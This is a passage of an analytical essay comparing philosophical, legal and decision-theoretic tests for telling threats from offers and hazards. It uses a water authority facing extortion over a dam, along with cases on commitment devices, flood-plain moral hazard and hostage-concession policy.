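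Two factory owners on an island illustrate the condition about prevention. The first kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach to starve, and returns the next day to offer him a miserable job. The second owns the only other factory, finds the man before the first owner returns, and makes the same proposal. Both exploit him, but in Zimmerman's view only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, a rescuer who demands a swimmer's life savings exploits the swimmer if he merely happened to pass by, but coerces the swimmer if he threw the swimmer in or quietly removed the life jacket from the boat before it capsized.

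The water authority could use this condition to detect a trick that it would otherwise miss. An engineer might truthfully report natural corrosion after removing the spare gate from the authority's store so that it had to buy a new one.

Zimmerman is less sure whether the prevention must be intentional. He compares two prosecutors who charge a defendant with heroin trafficking and later offer a plea bargain. One brings the charge because he thinks he can prove it. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into pleading guilty. Both have put the defendant in a bad position, but Zimmerman thinks that only the second coerces. Intention therefore seems to matter in this case, but he does not know whether it always does, so his account leaves the accidental photographer unclassified.

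### What the recipient ought to have

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the standard defence of a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if the proposer indicates that refusing will leave the recipient worse off than he or she ought to be. Wertheimer thinks this is often best understood as a proposal to violate the recipient's rights. For the threat to coerce, the recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet not excuse them for committing a murder. The water authority cannot use this second requirement, because it is trying to decide whether giving in is reasonable.

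The moral baseline has clear advantages. According to Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*, defenders of this baseline want to explain why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. They also want to explain why coerced consent is invalid, and they think that in many cases pressure invalidates consent only if it is wrongful. Their opponents reply that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone legitimately.

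A larger problem is that we need a theory of rights before we can classify any proposal. If a drowning swimmer has a right to an easy rescue, a passer-by who demands $10,000 for it has made a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that if the swimmer has no such right, the passer-by can demand an exorbitant sum without threatening or coercing anybody. The addict presumably has no right to drugs, so the dealer who wants somebody beaten up has only made an offer. Zimmerman borrows another case from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and the cause is just, but the donor still seems to be using a coercive threat.

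### Contract law and the contrived threat

Judges have had to draw this line. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an American summary of contract law, a party can escape a contract if an "improper threat" induced them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. Some improper threats are threats to do something illegal, which are easy to condemn. It is harder to explain why judges set aside some agreements obtained by threats of lawful action but not others.

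Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a single test for these cases. A threat is contrived, and therefore coercive, when the threatened action would not have occurred if threats had been impossible. If the action would have occurred anyway, the speaker has given an uncontrived warning.

The best-known example is *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico* (1902). Fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus 2 cents per salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the fixed pay to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not get replacements in time, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the new terms. It found that the fishermen had no valid reason to stop, and by stopping they would have lost their wages and had to pay for their own passage home. Elhauge concludes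 that they would have fished if they had been unable to make the threat.

Elhauge then supposes instead that another firm in Alaska had offered the men $90 and that they were too poor to pay damages for leaving. They would then have left whether or not they could warn the company, and the company would have wanted a warning so that it could keep them for $100. Elhauge's main argument for the test is that deterring a contrived threat prevents the harm, while deterring an uncontrived warning only means that the harm happens without notice.

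A threatened act can be lawful, as in *Wolf v Marlton Corp.* (1959). A couple who had contracted to buy a new house decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to someone undesirable, which would reduce the value of the builder's neighbouring land. They were free to sell to anyone, but the court held that it would be wrongful to choose such a buyer out of pure malice. A seller who limits the sale to undesirable buyers can expect a lower price, so Elhauge infers that the couple would not have limited their sale this way except as a threat.

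A contrived threat can be credible. Elhauge calls a threat credible if the speaker would carry it out after a refusal, and speakers sometimes do so out of anger or to protect their reputations, even when they would never have acted without first making the threat. If a stranger will blow up a dam when the authority refuses to pay, but would never have thought of attacking it without the hope of money, the threat is both credible and contrived. An exaggerated warning can also be contrived. If the couple had a 50% chance of ending up with an undesirable buyer in an ordinary sale but said it was certain, the extra 50 percentage points would be contrived.

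### Threats as moves in a game

Decision theorists have approached the same problem because they want an agent that can refuse extortion and still trade. Armstrong models extortion as a short game. The first player either leaves things at the default or makes a threat. The second player can then surrender or resist, and if they resist, the first can carry out the threat or drop it. The threat is extortion if carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than the default and the first player made it only to get the victim to surrender. A seller who threatens to walk away is not extorting the buyer, because the buyer would only return to the default. Whether the demand is just does not matter, so many civil-rights boycotts would count as extortion if the default is that customers keep buying as usual.

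Whether a proposal counts as a threat depends on the default it is compared with, and Armstrong had hoped to do without a default. *Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013) contrasts "pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" with "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop". Armstrong argues that the two cases have the same future if you pay and the same future if you don't, and differ only in the assumed default.

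One reader, Oscar Cunningham, answered that trade and blackmail are both problems about dividing a gain. If a trinket is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to a collector, a sale creates £991 for them to share. Suppose someone holds letters whose publication would cost the holder £M and the victim £N. Compared with publication, burning the letters creates a gain of £(M + N), and the obvious division is for each to keep what they were spared. A blackmailer who also wants money is asking for more than that share, so someone who always insists on a fair division will refuse. This explains why blackmail feels insulting, but the division seems obvious only to someone who already takes unpublished letters as the default.

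Paul Christiano has suggested instead using the target's reputation to distinguish extortion from trade. The target of extortion is better off if others know that it will not respond, while in trade it is better off if others know that it will. For example, people who never buy lose out because shopkeepers do not bring them goods. Christiano also describes the default as what would happen if the other party did not think extortion or trade was possible, which is very close to Elhauge's test.

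Elhauge's and Christiano's tests give different results for a stranger who sends a threatening letter to every water authority in the country without researching any of them. The stranger would not attack a dam without the hope of being paid, so the threat is contrived by Elhauge's test. But a reputation for refusing to pay would not have stopped the stranger from writing to an authority, so by Christiano's test the authority is not a target of extortion.

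### Seven proposals compared

The table applies the tests to the cases so far, assuming the following. The gunman would not shoot people if he had nothing to gain by it. The slave-owner would otherwise go on beating the slave. The dealer would otherwise have gone on selling for $20, and the addict has no other supplier. The swimmer has a right to an easy rescue, but this rescuer would otherwise have sailed past and is charging an outrageous price. The photographer is entitled to publish the picture and would have done so. The stranger wrote to this authority because it seemed likely to pay, and otherwise had no interest in the dam.

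| Test | Gunman | Slave-owner | Dealer | Rescuer | Photographer | Engineer | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted course of events, or the game with that as its default | threat | offer | threat | offer | offer | warning | threat |
| Whichever course the recipient prefers (Nozick) | threat | threat | threat | threat | offer | warning | threat |
| Proposer subtracted, plus the power conditions (Frankfurt) | threat | threat | threat | threat | threat | warning | threat |
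| Predicted course plus prevention | threat | coercive offer | threat | exploitative offer | unsettled | warning | threat |
| What the recipient ought to have (Wertheimer) | threat | threat | offer | threat | offer | warning | threat |
| Contrived or uncontrived | threat | warning | threat | warning | warning | warning | threat |
| Better off if known to refuse (Christiano) | threat | offer | threat | offer | offer | warning | threat |

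All the tests give the same result for the gunman and the two dam letters, so an authority that received only letters like those could use any of the tests. On these assumptions, the tests that use no moral terms also sort the proposals in nearly the same way. They differ when the proposer's habits or tastes are themselves a way of getting paid.

### Habitual abusers

Suppose a gang has wrecked one of the authority's pumps every month for ten years and now proposes to skip a month for a fee. Compared with the predicted course of events, the gang is offering an improvement. With that baseline, extortionists can make a threat count as an offer by doing the harm regularly first and selling relief from it later. Elhauge makes a related complaint about the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished threats from warnings by what one could have predicted just before the threat, rather than by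 what would have happened in a world where no threat was possible. By Elhauge's test, if the gang would never have touched the pumps without the prospect of a fee, the whole ten-year campaign is part of the threat.

This does not help the slave whose owner simply likes beating people. By the contrived-threat test the owner is giving a warning, and many people would find that conclusion monstrous. Elhauge has two replies. The first is that the test covers only threats of otherwise lawful acts, so it isn't needed to condemn a beating. The second is that mixing moral and predictive baselines, as Nozick does, perversely leads to more immoral conduct. Applied to the slave, the argument would be that if a rule discourages the owner from proposing the bargain, the slave is beaten. That is a good reason for the slave to accept, but it doesn't make the proposal innocent, and Zimmerman's phrase "coercive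 offer" seems a fairer description.

One commenter on the online post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* noticed that if a threat is a harm the threatener would not otherwise do, people who expect to make threats have an incentive to become sadistic, so that they would do the harm anyway and their threats would look like offers. The commenter answered that these people would not have changed themselves unless they had expected their victims to respond to incentives, so the change is itself part of the threat. The answer seems right, but it moves the baseline further into the past and gives no rule for where to stop.

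### Worlds that nobody can observe

A more general objection is that nobody can observe the no-threat world. Nozick raised a version of it in discussing someone who says "if you do that, I will punish you". To classify this statement, he would subtract only that one act of punishment, because nobody knows what a world without any punishment would be like. Zimmerman replied that this is only a difficulty about knowledge, and that we may use a world without a whole type of act as a baseline when we can say what that world would be like.

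We can often say enough about the baseline to identify a contrived threat. The court in the Alaska case needed to know only whether the fishermen had any reason to go home, not what a world without threats would look like. Elhauge treats the lack of such a reason as powerful evidence that the threat is contrived. The authority can likewise ask what the stranger would gain from a ruined dam if no money changed hands. If the stranger would gain nothing, the threat is almost certainly contrived. The authority can be much less sure if the stranger lost a farm when the reservoir was built, or belongs to a group that wants the city destroyed.

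Christiano's test requires a different kind of guess, about what others would do if they believed something different about the target. Christiano concedes that decision theory cannot yet handle such suppositions well enough to give clean answers. Another commenter on the same online post objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not well defined, since any agent must respond to something. The authority can avoid that problem by comparing itself with a real body, such as a neighbouring authority that has refused every demand for years and still gets some letters.

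### Hard bargains

Cunningham had earlier suggested calling a commitment blackmail if it makes the target wish it had first committed to refusing. Armstrong replied that this covered every example he had come up with, including ordinary sales. If a seller commits to accepting no less than 99.9% of what an item is worth to the buyer, the buyer will wish they had first committed to refusing such a price. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade, and left open whether a finished theory would treat it and blackmail as the same problem.

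Christiano's test is equally broad. This breadth is useful for an agent that gives catastrophe extra weight, though critics may think it shows that the test does not capture what "threat" means. Suppose only one contractor can repair the corroded gate. If the contractor knows which rule the authority follows, it can charge almost as much as the stranger could have demanded. Nobody has made a threat, and the gate would be corroded whatever the authority's policy was, but the price depends on what the contractor expects the authority to pay. A clause that applied only to deliberate threats would not protect the authority here. The authority would be better off paying fair prices and refusing outrageous ones, provided that it could convince contractors that this was its policy.

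### The agent's question and the court's

An agent deciding whether to discount a catastrophe needs to know whether its readiness to pay makes the danger, or the price of avoiding it, greater. Christiano's test asks this directly, so it suits such an agent best. Whether the other party is behaving wrongly has no bearing on the answer. A gang that would wreck the pumps for fun, whether or not anyone ever paid, is in this respect like rust, and paying it to stop is like paying for a repair. (If the payment attracts other gangs, that is a separate cost.)

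The answer can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the authority believes that a quarter of the strangers who could destroy the dam would do it even if they could not demand money. Then 2.5 of the 10 expected deaths deserve the same weight as deaths from corrosion, and the other 7.5 depend on the prospect of payment.

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* takes the more sceptical view that "blackmail" is only what it feels like when the mind recommends not cooperating, and is not a feature of the situation that one could detect beforehand. Someone who holds the policy view can accept this without much loss, because the authority can still compare its two policies by the letters they attract, without classifying any of them as threats. The responsibility view does need that classification. Christiano's test doesn't suit it, because it leaves out the stranger who writes to every authority,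 so the view needs a test based on what the threatener does, such as Wertheimer's.

A court must instead decide whether an agreement should stand, usually after the victim has given in. It would make little sense for the judge to ask whether the victim would have done better with a reputation for refusing, since the law exists partly to protect people who could never acquire one. The usual objection to moral baselines is weaker in court, because legislation and earlier cases already specify most of the rights a judge needs to set such a baseline. A judge can also hear witnesses on what the threatener would otherwise have done, which the authority must guess from a letter.

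If the photographer would have published the picture, the couple gain by paying, and by Elhauge's test the photographer has not coerced them. Elhauge still defends the law against blackmail in such cases, because the payment suppresses information that people outside the bargain, such as the couple's spouses, have an interest in knowing.

Even the law may have no single test for coercion. According to *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), Wertheimer rejected the idea that all claims of coercion have the same truth conditions. Pressure that invalidates a confession may not clear someone of responsibility for a crime committed under the same pressure. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson argues that a convincing bluff is likely to be a worse wrong, and a different kind of wrong, than a deliberately false warning about some other danger. Judges can use this distinction, but the authority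 can mostly ignore it. A bluffing stranger and a contractor who invents corrosion pose the same problem to the authority, because both want money to prevent something that was never going to happen and both are likely to write again if the authority pays.

The agent and the court can therefore apply their tests to the same payment, reach opposite conclusions, and both be right. If the gang would have wrecked the pumps anyway and keeps its bargains, the authority may be right to pay the fee, and a judge would still be right to order the gang to return it.

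## Threats that resemble hazards and hazards that respond to policy

The stranger's letter differs from corrosion in two ways. Someone has made the harm conditional on a demand, and the danger would have been smaller if people had expected the authority to refuse. These features usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suppose a fanatic believes God wants a statue removed from the dam. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is both able and willing to destroy the dam unless the authority removes the statue. Removing it would cost the equivalent of one life. He would make the same demand of any authority, however unlikely it was to agree, and he would keep his word. This is a deliberate threat, but the authority's policy has no effect on its probability. Now suppose families build houses on a flood plain because they expect the authority to build a levee, an embankment that holds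 back the river. Nobody has threatened anyone, but the families are in danger because of what they expect the authority to do.

The table gives each position's verdict on four cases, assuming that the authority would save more lives by acting than it gives up, and that acting would have no later side effects. Where policy affects the danger, a further assumption is that the effect is strong enough to make refusal the better policy.

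| | Policy does not affect the danger | Policy affects the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate threat | The fanatic and the statue. Source-neutral view: remove it. Policy view: remove it. Responsibility view: may refuse. | The stranger who studied the authority. Source-neutral view: pay. Policy view: refuse. Responsibility view: may refuse. |
| Natural hazard | The corroding gate. All three views: repair it. | The houses on the flood plain. Source-neutral view: build the levee. Policy view: refuse to build it. Responsibility view: build it. |

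People who hold the policy view and people who hold the responsibility view can agree about the gate and the stranger, so those cases do not reveal which view someone holds. The fanatic and the flood plain do. (If the fanatic would destroy the dam even with the statue gone, removing it would save nobody, and everyone would leave it alone.)

### Threateners who bind themselves

A fanatic's zeal keeps deterrence from working on him. An ordinary extortionist can get a similar advantage by giving up the power to call off his threat. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) treats the threatener's problem as making the threat plausible enough despite that loss.

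*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980) describes several ways to make a threat credible by giving up the choice not to carry it out. A driver can intimidate another by going too fast to stop, and a ruler can give the power to punish to sadists, who will enjoy using it. In another example, someone threatens to blow their own brains out over your new suit unless you hand over the last slice of toast. Your response depends on whether you know that they have arranged to have no choice.

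Governments have considered machines for this purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) describes Dead Hand, a Soviet system that monitored sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a bunker, so a human still made the last decision. To find out whether full automation would make a threat more convincing, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and randomly varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO out. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence that automating the launch helped further, but the results were inconsistent. The automated threats also had a drawback for Russia, since members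 of the public who read them favoured more military spending than those who read the vague threat. These are reactions to an imagined crisis, but they suggest that a threatener may gain from binding itself.

Threateners who bind themselves in advance create a dilemma for the water authority. Suppose the stranger wires the dam to a timer that only a payment can stop, and then writes to demand the money. Schelling remarks that when someone binds themselves before speaking, the announcement is in effect a warning, because it truthfully reports what will happen. The authority's policy could have deterred the stranger before the timer started, but it can't now. If the authority therefore treats the danger as a hazard and pays, anyone whose demand it would otherwise have refused can get the money by setting a timer first. If it refuses, it accepts a flood even though refusing can no longer change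 the stranger's mind.

One reply is that an agent should ignore any binding that someone made in order to influence it. This makes sense on the policy view, because the stranger bought the timer only in the hope of being paid, and fewer people will buy timers to use against an authority that ignores them. The functional agent reasons this way about the blackmailer's unstoppable program. When people turn themselves into fanatics, or buy machines, to make their threats convincing, the policy view also suggests moving the baseline back to the time before anyone had acted on an expectation about the authority's response.

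The reply is harder to defend when the machine clearly works. Suppose engineers find the timer and raise the chance of disaster from the 1 in 10,000 based on a stranger's letter to 1 in 2. Refusing then has an expected toll of 50,000 deaths, compared with 1 for complying. By the threat-rate condition, an authority that minimises expected deaths should refuse only if refusal cuts the number of such timers more than 50,000-fold. For a risk-weighted authority with r(x) = x⁵, the threshold is nearly 97,000-fold.

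Refusal may well deter timers better than it deters letters, because a stranger with a timer has more to lose. Suppose payment is worth G to the stranger, and the destruction of the dam, with a long prison sentence to follow, would cost him 4G. If he expects payment with probability π, setting the timer is worthwhile only when

π × G > (1 − π) × 4G

which means that π must exceed 80%. An authority that people expect to refuse one time in four is therefore safe from strangers who reason like this, whereas a bluffer who risks only a stamp will write at much lower odds. What remains is the stranger who misjudges the authority. Schelling allows for such mistakes, and notes that because of them even a fully committed threat may go unheeded. For the authority that minimises expected deaths, they would have to be rarer than about 1 in 50,000.

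The reply also faces a difficulty of principle, because a law that forbids the authority to pay is itself a binding that legislators made to influence strangers. If everyone should ignore bindings of this kind, strangers should ignore the law. For Schelling, the advantage goes to whoever commits first and lets the other know. That explains who wins but not who ought to win, and if each side commits without learning of the other's commitment, the dam is destroyed. A defender of the reply can answer that the timer leaves the city worse off than if the stranger had never appeared, while the law leaves the stranger no worse off. But this answer relies on a baseline, which the policy view had seemed not to need. The authority's practical advantage is that a statute can be in force for years before the stranger buys the timer, so he has little excuse for not knowing about it.

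Finally, a binding can outlast the authority it was meant to influence. Suppose the stranger set the timer to extort money from an earlier authority known for paying, then died, and a new authority with new rules finds it. The new authority's policy did not lead to the timer, so on the policy view the new authority should pay to stop the timer, as it would pay to repair a gate, unless paying would encourage others to make threats.

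### Houses on a flood plain

The flood plain example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). They suppose that society would be best off if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but that once people live there, the government does best to build costly flood defences. People would live elsewhere if they knew the government would never build these defences, but they know it will if enough of them move in. So unless a law forbids building houses there, people build them, and army engineers then put up dams and levees.

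At each stage the government chooses well, given what has already happened, and the result is still worse than if it had been bound by a rule. Kydland and Prescott explain why with two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what private people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S how well society does. In the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government that looks for the best π₂ takes x₁ as given. But people chose x₁ partly because of the π₂ they expected. The full effect of π₂ on S therefore includes the term

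∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much building changes with the defences people expect. The bracket is the value of that building to society, both directly and through its effect on what people do later. Choosing the best policy at each stage gives the best overall plan only if this term is zero. For corrosion it is zero, because expected policy doesn't affect how steel corrodes. In general, in their words, economic planning is "not a game against nature".

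The calculation resembles the one for letters. Suppose that 1,000 households will build on the plain if they expect a levee, and 100 if they do not. Without a levee, floods will cause one expected death per 100 households, and a levee that stops the floods costs the equivalent of 8 lives. Once 1,000 households have settled there, the levee saves 10 lives, so the authority builds it. If everyone had known that the authority would not build, there would be 100 households and 1 expected death. An authority that gives flood deaths five times the weight would count that death as 5, which is still less than the levee's cost of 8, so it should also prefer the policy of not building.

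Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas that had none, an effect that faded over decades. These were levees that people could already see, so the finding does not support the argument's other claim, that people build early in order to get a levee. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, models how developers and residents who take flood risk into account respond to a sea wall proposed by the Indonesian government. Hsiao finds that the prospect of protection keeps people on the coast even in the long run, and that incentives to settle inland reduce the problem.

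The authority must do more than announce that it will not help. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) discusses the related case of disaster relief. Officials say they will not provide it, but they pay after television shows rooftops sticking out of the water. People learn to watch what officials do, so only a binding rule, such as a constitutional amendment, will convince them. But Buol and Vaughan point out that a rigid rule would also abandon people whose river hardly ever floods. An official with a reputation for keeping promises could help the victims of a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a wave of building. In the table's terms, an exception does no harm when the danger does not respond to it.

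Refusing to protect the flood plain is morally harder than refusing the stranger. Some of the 100 remaining households would lose members so that 900 others would stay away, and there would be no wrongdoer to blame. The authority also has a better option for the flood plain, which is to have the legislature ban building there. A legal ban has not stopped the stranger, who wrote even though extortion is already illegal.

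### Threats that leave something to chance

Some harms are accidents that someone has deliberately made more likely. In Schelling's example, nobody believes a person in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The threat is much more convincing if the person instead rocks the boat so that it might tip over, because they need not decide to drown anyone. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. His ideal version is a small box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it stops on a certain number. Its owner cannot switch it off until the other side has complied. Brinkmanship, in his sense, means deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not fully control.

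One advantage of such a threat is that if the other side turns out to be unable to back down, a threatener who created a 1 in 20 chance of war still has a 19 in 20 chance of escaping it. But the risk must be small, because it begins at once. At 1% a week, a target that needs four weeks to comply faces a total risk of about 4%. At 20% a week, the total is 59%, so the disaster will probably happen before the target can comply.

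Suppose a man moors a barge full of old mining explosives against the dam, lives aboard, and offers to tow it away for a fee. The barge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding by accident each day. Next to it floats an identical barge, abandoned by a bankrupt quarry. Neither barge is there because anyone wants an explosion. On the source-neutral view, the authority should pay the same price to remove either one. On the policy view, it should consider which barge would be there if everyone expected it never to pay, and only the quarry's would. The responsibility view distinguishes the barges in the same way, because Gewirth's principle of the intervening action covers people who cause harm recklessly. The explosion would be an accident, but the man controls whether the city remains exposed to it, and he will end that exposure only for a fee.

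Cases where the risk is a side effect are harder to classify. Schelling notes that when Soviet pressure increased tension, American forces went on alert, which made a war by false alarm more likely whether or not anybody meant it as a threat. An alert that a government orders only as a precaution is a hazard, like the quarry's barge. If the government also hopes that the risk will frighten its opponent, the alert is partly a hazard and partly a threat, and a test of intention can't classify it cleanly. The opponent can still ask how much less dangerous the alert would be if the opponent had a reputation for not backing down.

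Agents who give catastrophe extra weight are especially vulnerable to this kind of threat, since the extra weight falls mainly on small probabilities. Suppose the man on the barge weighs risks in the ordinary way, and each day brings a 1% chance of an explosion. An authority with r(x) = x⁵ treats that chance as 4.9%. If the two have equally much to lose and each waits for the other to give in, the authority finds each day of waiting about five times as bad as the man does. The authority also doesn't learn much by waiting because, as Schelling says, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe.

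### Harm that follows disobedience without a word

An extortionist can work without making an explicit threat. In Christiano's post *Implicit extortion*, the manipulator harms the target whenever it disobeys, as with the learning algorithm that pays $100 a day to avoid cyberattacks. Suppose that each attack costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150, and that the algorithm refuses one time in ten to explore the alternative. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900 and pays for one attack, making a profit of $400. The algorithm learns that paying costs $100 and refusing costs $150, so it keeps paying.

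In general, extortion of this kind is profitable, roughly, when

(gain to manipulator ÷ cost to target of complying) × (harm to target ÷ cost to manipulator of attacking) > ε

where ε is the share of occasions on which the target experiments with refusing. In the example the left side is 1 × 0.3 and ε is 0.1. The manipulator can even begin with rewards, paying the target $20 for every $10 it sends, then gradually reduce the reward and introduce the punishment.

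Daily attacks are easy to recognise, but some threats look like natural hazards. Suppose a maintenance firm secretly damages one of the water authority's pumps whenever a rival gets the work. The records show that pumps fail after the rival services them, so the authority stops hiring the rival, thinking it is avoiding a natural hazard. On the policy view, an authority that gives in to sabotage will get more of it, but it can act on that only if it realises the pumps are being sabotaged. Caution about catastrophe makes the sabotage easier to keep up, because an authority that worries about its dam will seldom try the rival. If it does so only once in 1,000 jobs, the firm hardly ever has to damage anything.

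A reader of the post suggested that the algorithm's basic fault is that it does not distinguish other agents from the rest of its environment, so it treats water balloons thrown by a mischievous child like rain from clouds. Christiano disagreed. He thinks the faults are bad decision theory, a lack of foresight, and a failure to recognise the consequences of giving in. A commenter replied that people find concepts like "agent" and "extortion" very useful, and that functional decision theory, though simpler in principle, may never be practical to compute outside toy problems. Christiano knows of no simple remedy. Anyone who learns from experience without fully understanding the causes is vulnerable to manipulation, including organisations that drop a practice because it "has always worked out poorly". They have to consider who might be manipulating them, and with what means and motives.

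### The termite letter

In implicit extortion, a threat looks like a hazard, whereas in XOR blackmail, a puzzle by Soares and Fallenstein, a hazard looks like a threat. A homeowner hears a rumour of a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. She receives the letter, which states this condition.

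An evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying means there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, anyone who knows she reasons this way can extract money from her by sending carefully designed good news.

But paying does not affect whether the house has termites. It is, in Soares and Levinstein's words, "simply changing when the letter is sent". Suppose 1 house in 100 has termites. Someone who would refuse to pay gets the letter only if her house is infested, and her expected loss is $10,000. Someone who would pay gets the letter only if her house is not infested, which happens 99% of the time, and then she pays $1,000. Her expected loss is $10,000 from termites plus $990 in payments, or $10,990.

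Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A causal agent treats both the infestation and the letter as settled before the choice, so paying just wastes $1,000. A functional agent thinks that a different decision would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether there were termites. If they refuse and then find termites, they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent thinks she would still have received the letter and had termites, which implies that the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The functional agent thinks she would have had termites but received no letter.

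The formula for the source-neutral view multiplies the harm by p − q, the amount by which paying lowers the probability of the flood. If someone sent the authority a letter like this about corrosion, p − q would be zero, so paying would have no benefit however heavily the authority weighted the flood. Even a maximin authority would refuse, because paying would leave the worst case in place and add the payment to the loss.

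### A graded rule for doubtful letters

The authority will often be unsure which kind of case it is facing. Let t be its credence, or degree of belief, that a letter is a threat, and let F be the cost of the further threats that paying a threatener would invite. As before, D is the price, p the probability of disaster after a refusal, L the harm, and w the extra weight on catastrophe. If payment would remove the danger, the authority should pay when

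wpL > D + tF

With t = 0, this is the comparison the authority used for the engineer. With t = 1, it becomes the threat-rate condition if F = (q₁/q₀ − 1) × D. A known payer receives q₁/q₀ letters for every letter that a known refuser receives and pays D for each, so F is the amount paid for the q₁/q₀ − 1 extra letters.

For the dam, D is 1, and wpL is 10 for an authority that minimises expected deaths and about 50 for one that gives disaster five times the weight. F is 19 if known payers get 20 letters for every one a known refuser gets, and 99 if they get 100. The table applies the rule to three letters about the dam.

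| Letter | t | D + tF when F = 19 | Verdict, w = 1 | Verdict, w = 5 | D + tF when F = 99 | Verdict, w = 1 | Verdict, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of corrosion from a well-known engineering firm | 0.01 | 1.19 | pay | pay | 1.99 | pay | pay |
| Unsigned report of corrosion that insists on one contractor | 0.3 | 6.7 | pay | pay | 30.7 | refuse | pay |
| The stranger's threat | 1 | 20 | refuse | pay | 100 | refuse | refuse |

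When F is 19, the authority that minimises expected deaths pays if t is below about 47%, and the authority with w = 5 pays even if it is certain that the letter is a threat. When F is 99, the first authority pays only if t is below about 9%, and the second only if t is below about 49%.

People with different views can use this rule and disagree about F. If the payment will stay secret, a person with the source-neutral view sets F at zero, because the payment will cause no further letters. A person with the policy view uses the full figure, because even a policy of paying in secret would attract letters from people who could predict it. On the policy view, t should also be the credence that the danger responds to the authority's policy, so t is zero for the fanatic even though he is certainly making a threat.

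The rule also gives strangers a reason to make their letters sound as if engineers wrote them. If people know that the authority pays whenever t is below 47%, a forger will try to write a letter for which the authority sets t at 40%. As forgeries multiply, the authority has to raise t for every letter of that kind, including honest ones. Inspecting the gate costs little by comparison and will expose an invented crack, but it will not expose a firm that has really damaged the pumps.

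## Whether refusing reduces threats: kidnapping, ransomware and nuclear coercion

The water authority's answer to the stranger depends on q₀/q₁, the number of threats a known refuser receives for each one a known payer receives. The ratios used so far, 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, were only examples. Researchers have measured something close to this ratio for kidnapping, but they disagree about the result. The evidence from ransomware and nuclear threats is less direct.

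### When a pledge never to negotiate works

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, the government chooses how much to spend on stopping hostage-takers and whether to bargain with those it fails to stop.

A simplified version shows how the two choices interact. Let θ be the probability that an attempt fails before the group has secured any hostages, which costs the group c. If the attempt succeeds, the government concedes with probability π, and the concession is worth m to the group. If the government refuses, the group still gets whatever the incident itself brings, such as publicity, worth n. An attempt is then worth making when

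(1 − θ) × [π × m + (1 − π) × n] > θ × c

If the government never concedes and publicity is worthless, the left side is zero and the group takes no hostages. With m = 100, n = 10, c = 20 and θ = 0.3, a group that expects no concession still takes hostages, because the left side is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the right side is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If better security raises θ to 0.4, the left side falls to 6 and the right side rises to 8, so the pledge not to concede deters the group. But if the government concedes only one time in ten, the left side rises to 11.4 and the group takes hostages again.

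According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), a pledge of this kind is effective only under four conditions, all of them doubtful in practice:

- **The pledge is credible.** A government that can still choose may give in when it sees who the hostages are. Only something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy penalty for breaking the pledge, would prevent that.
- **Nobody lacks relevant information.** In reality a kidnapper may not know the policy, and a government may not know how much a refusal will cost until someone has taken the hostages.
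- **The group gains only if the government concedes.** Many groups also want publicity or martyrdom.
- **Security spending is high enough that no attempt succeeds.** A government that could manage this would hardly need the pledge.

The third condition fits the stranger at the dam better than it fits most terrorists, because the stranger wants money and would gain nothing from destroying the dam. The first condition is harder for the authority to meet, because it would have to refuse while people downstream were asking it to pay.

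### Kidnappings and concessions

The United States has had a declared policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers since 1973, when members of Black September murdered the American ambassador and his deputy in Khartoum. In 2012 David Cohen, a US Treasury official, said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they understood that they would get no ransom.

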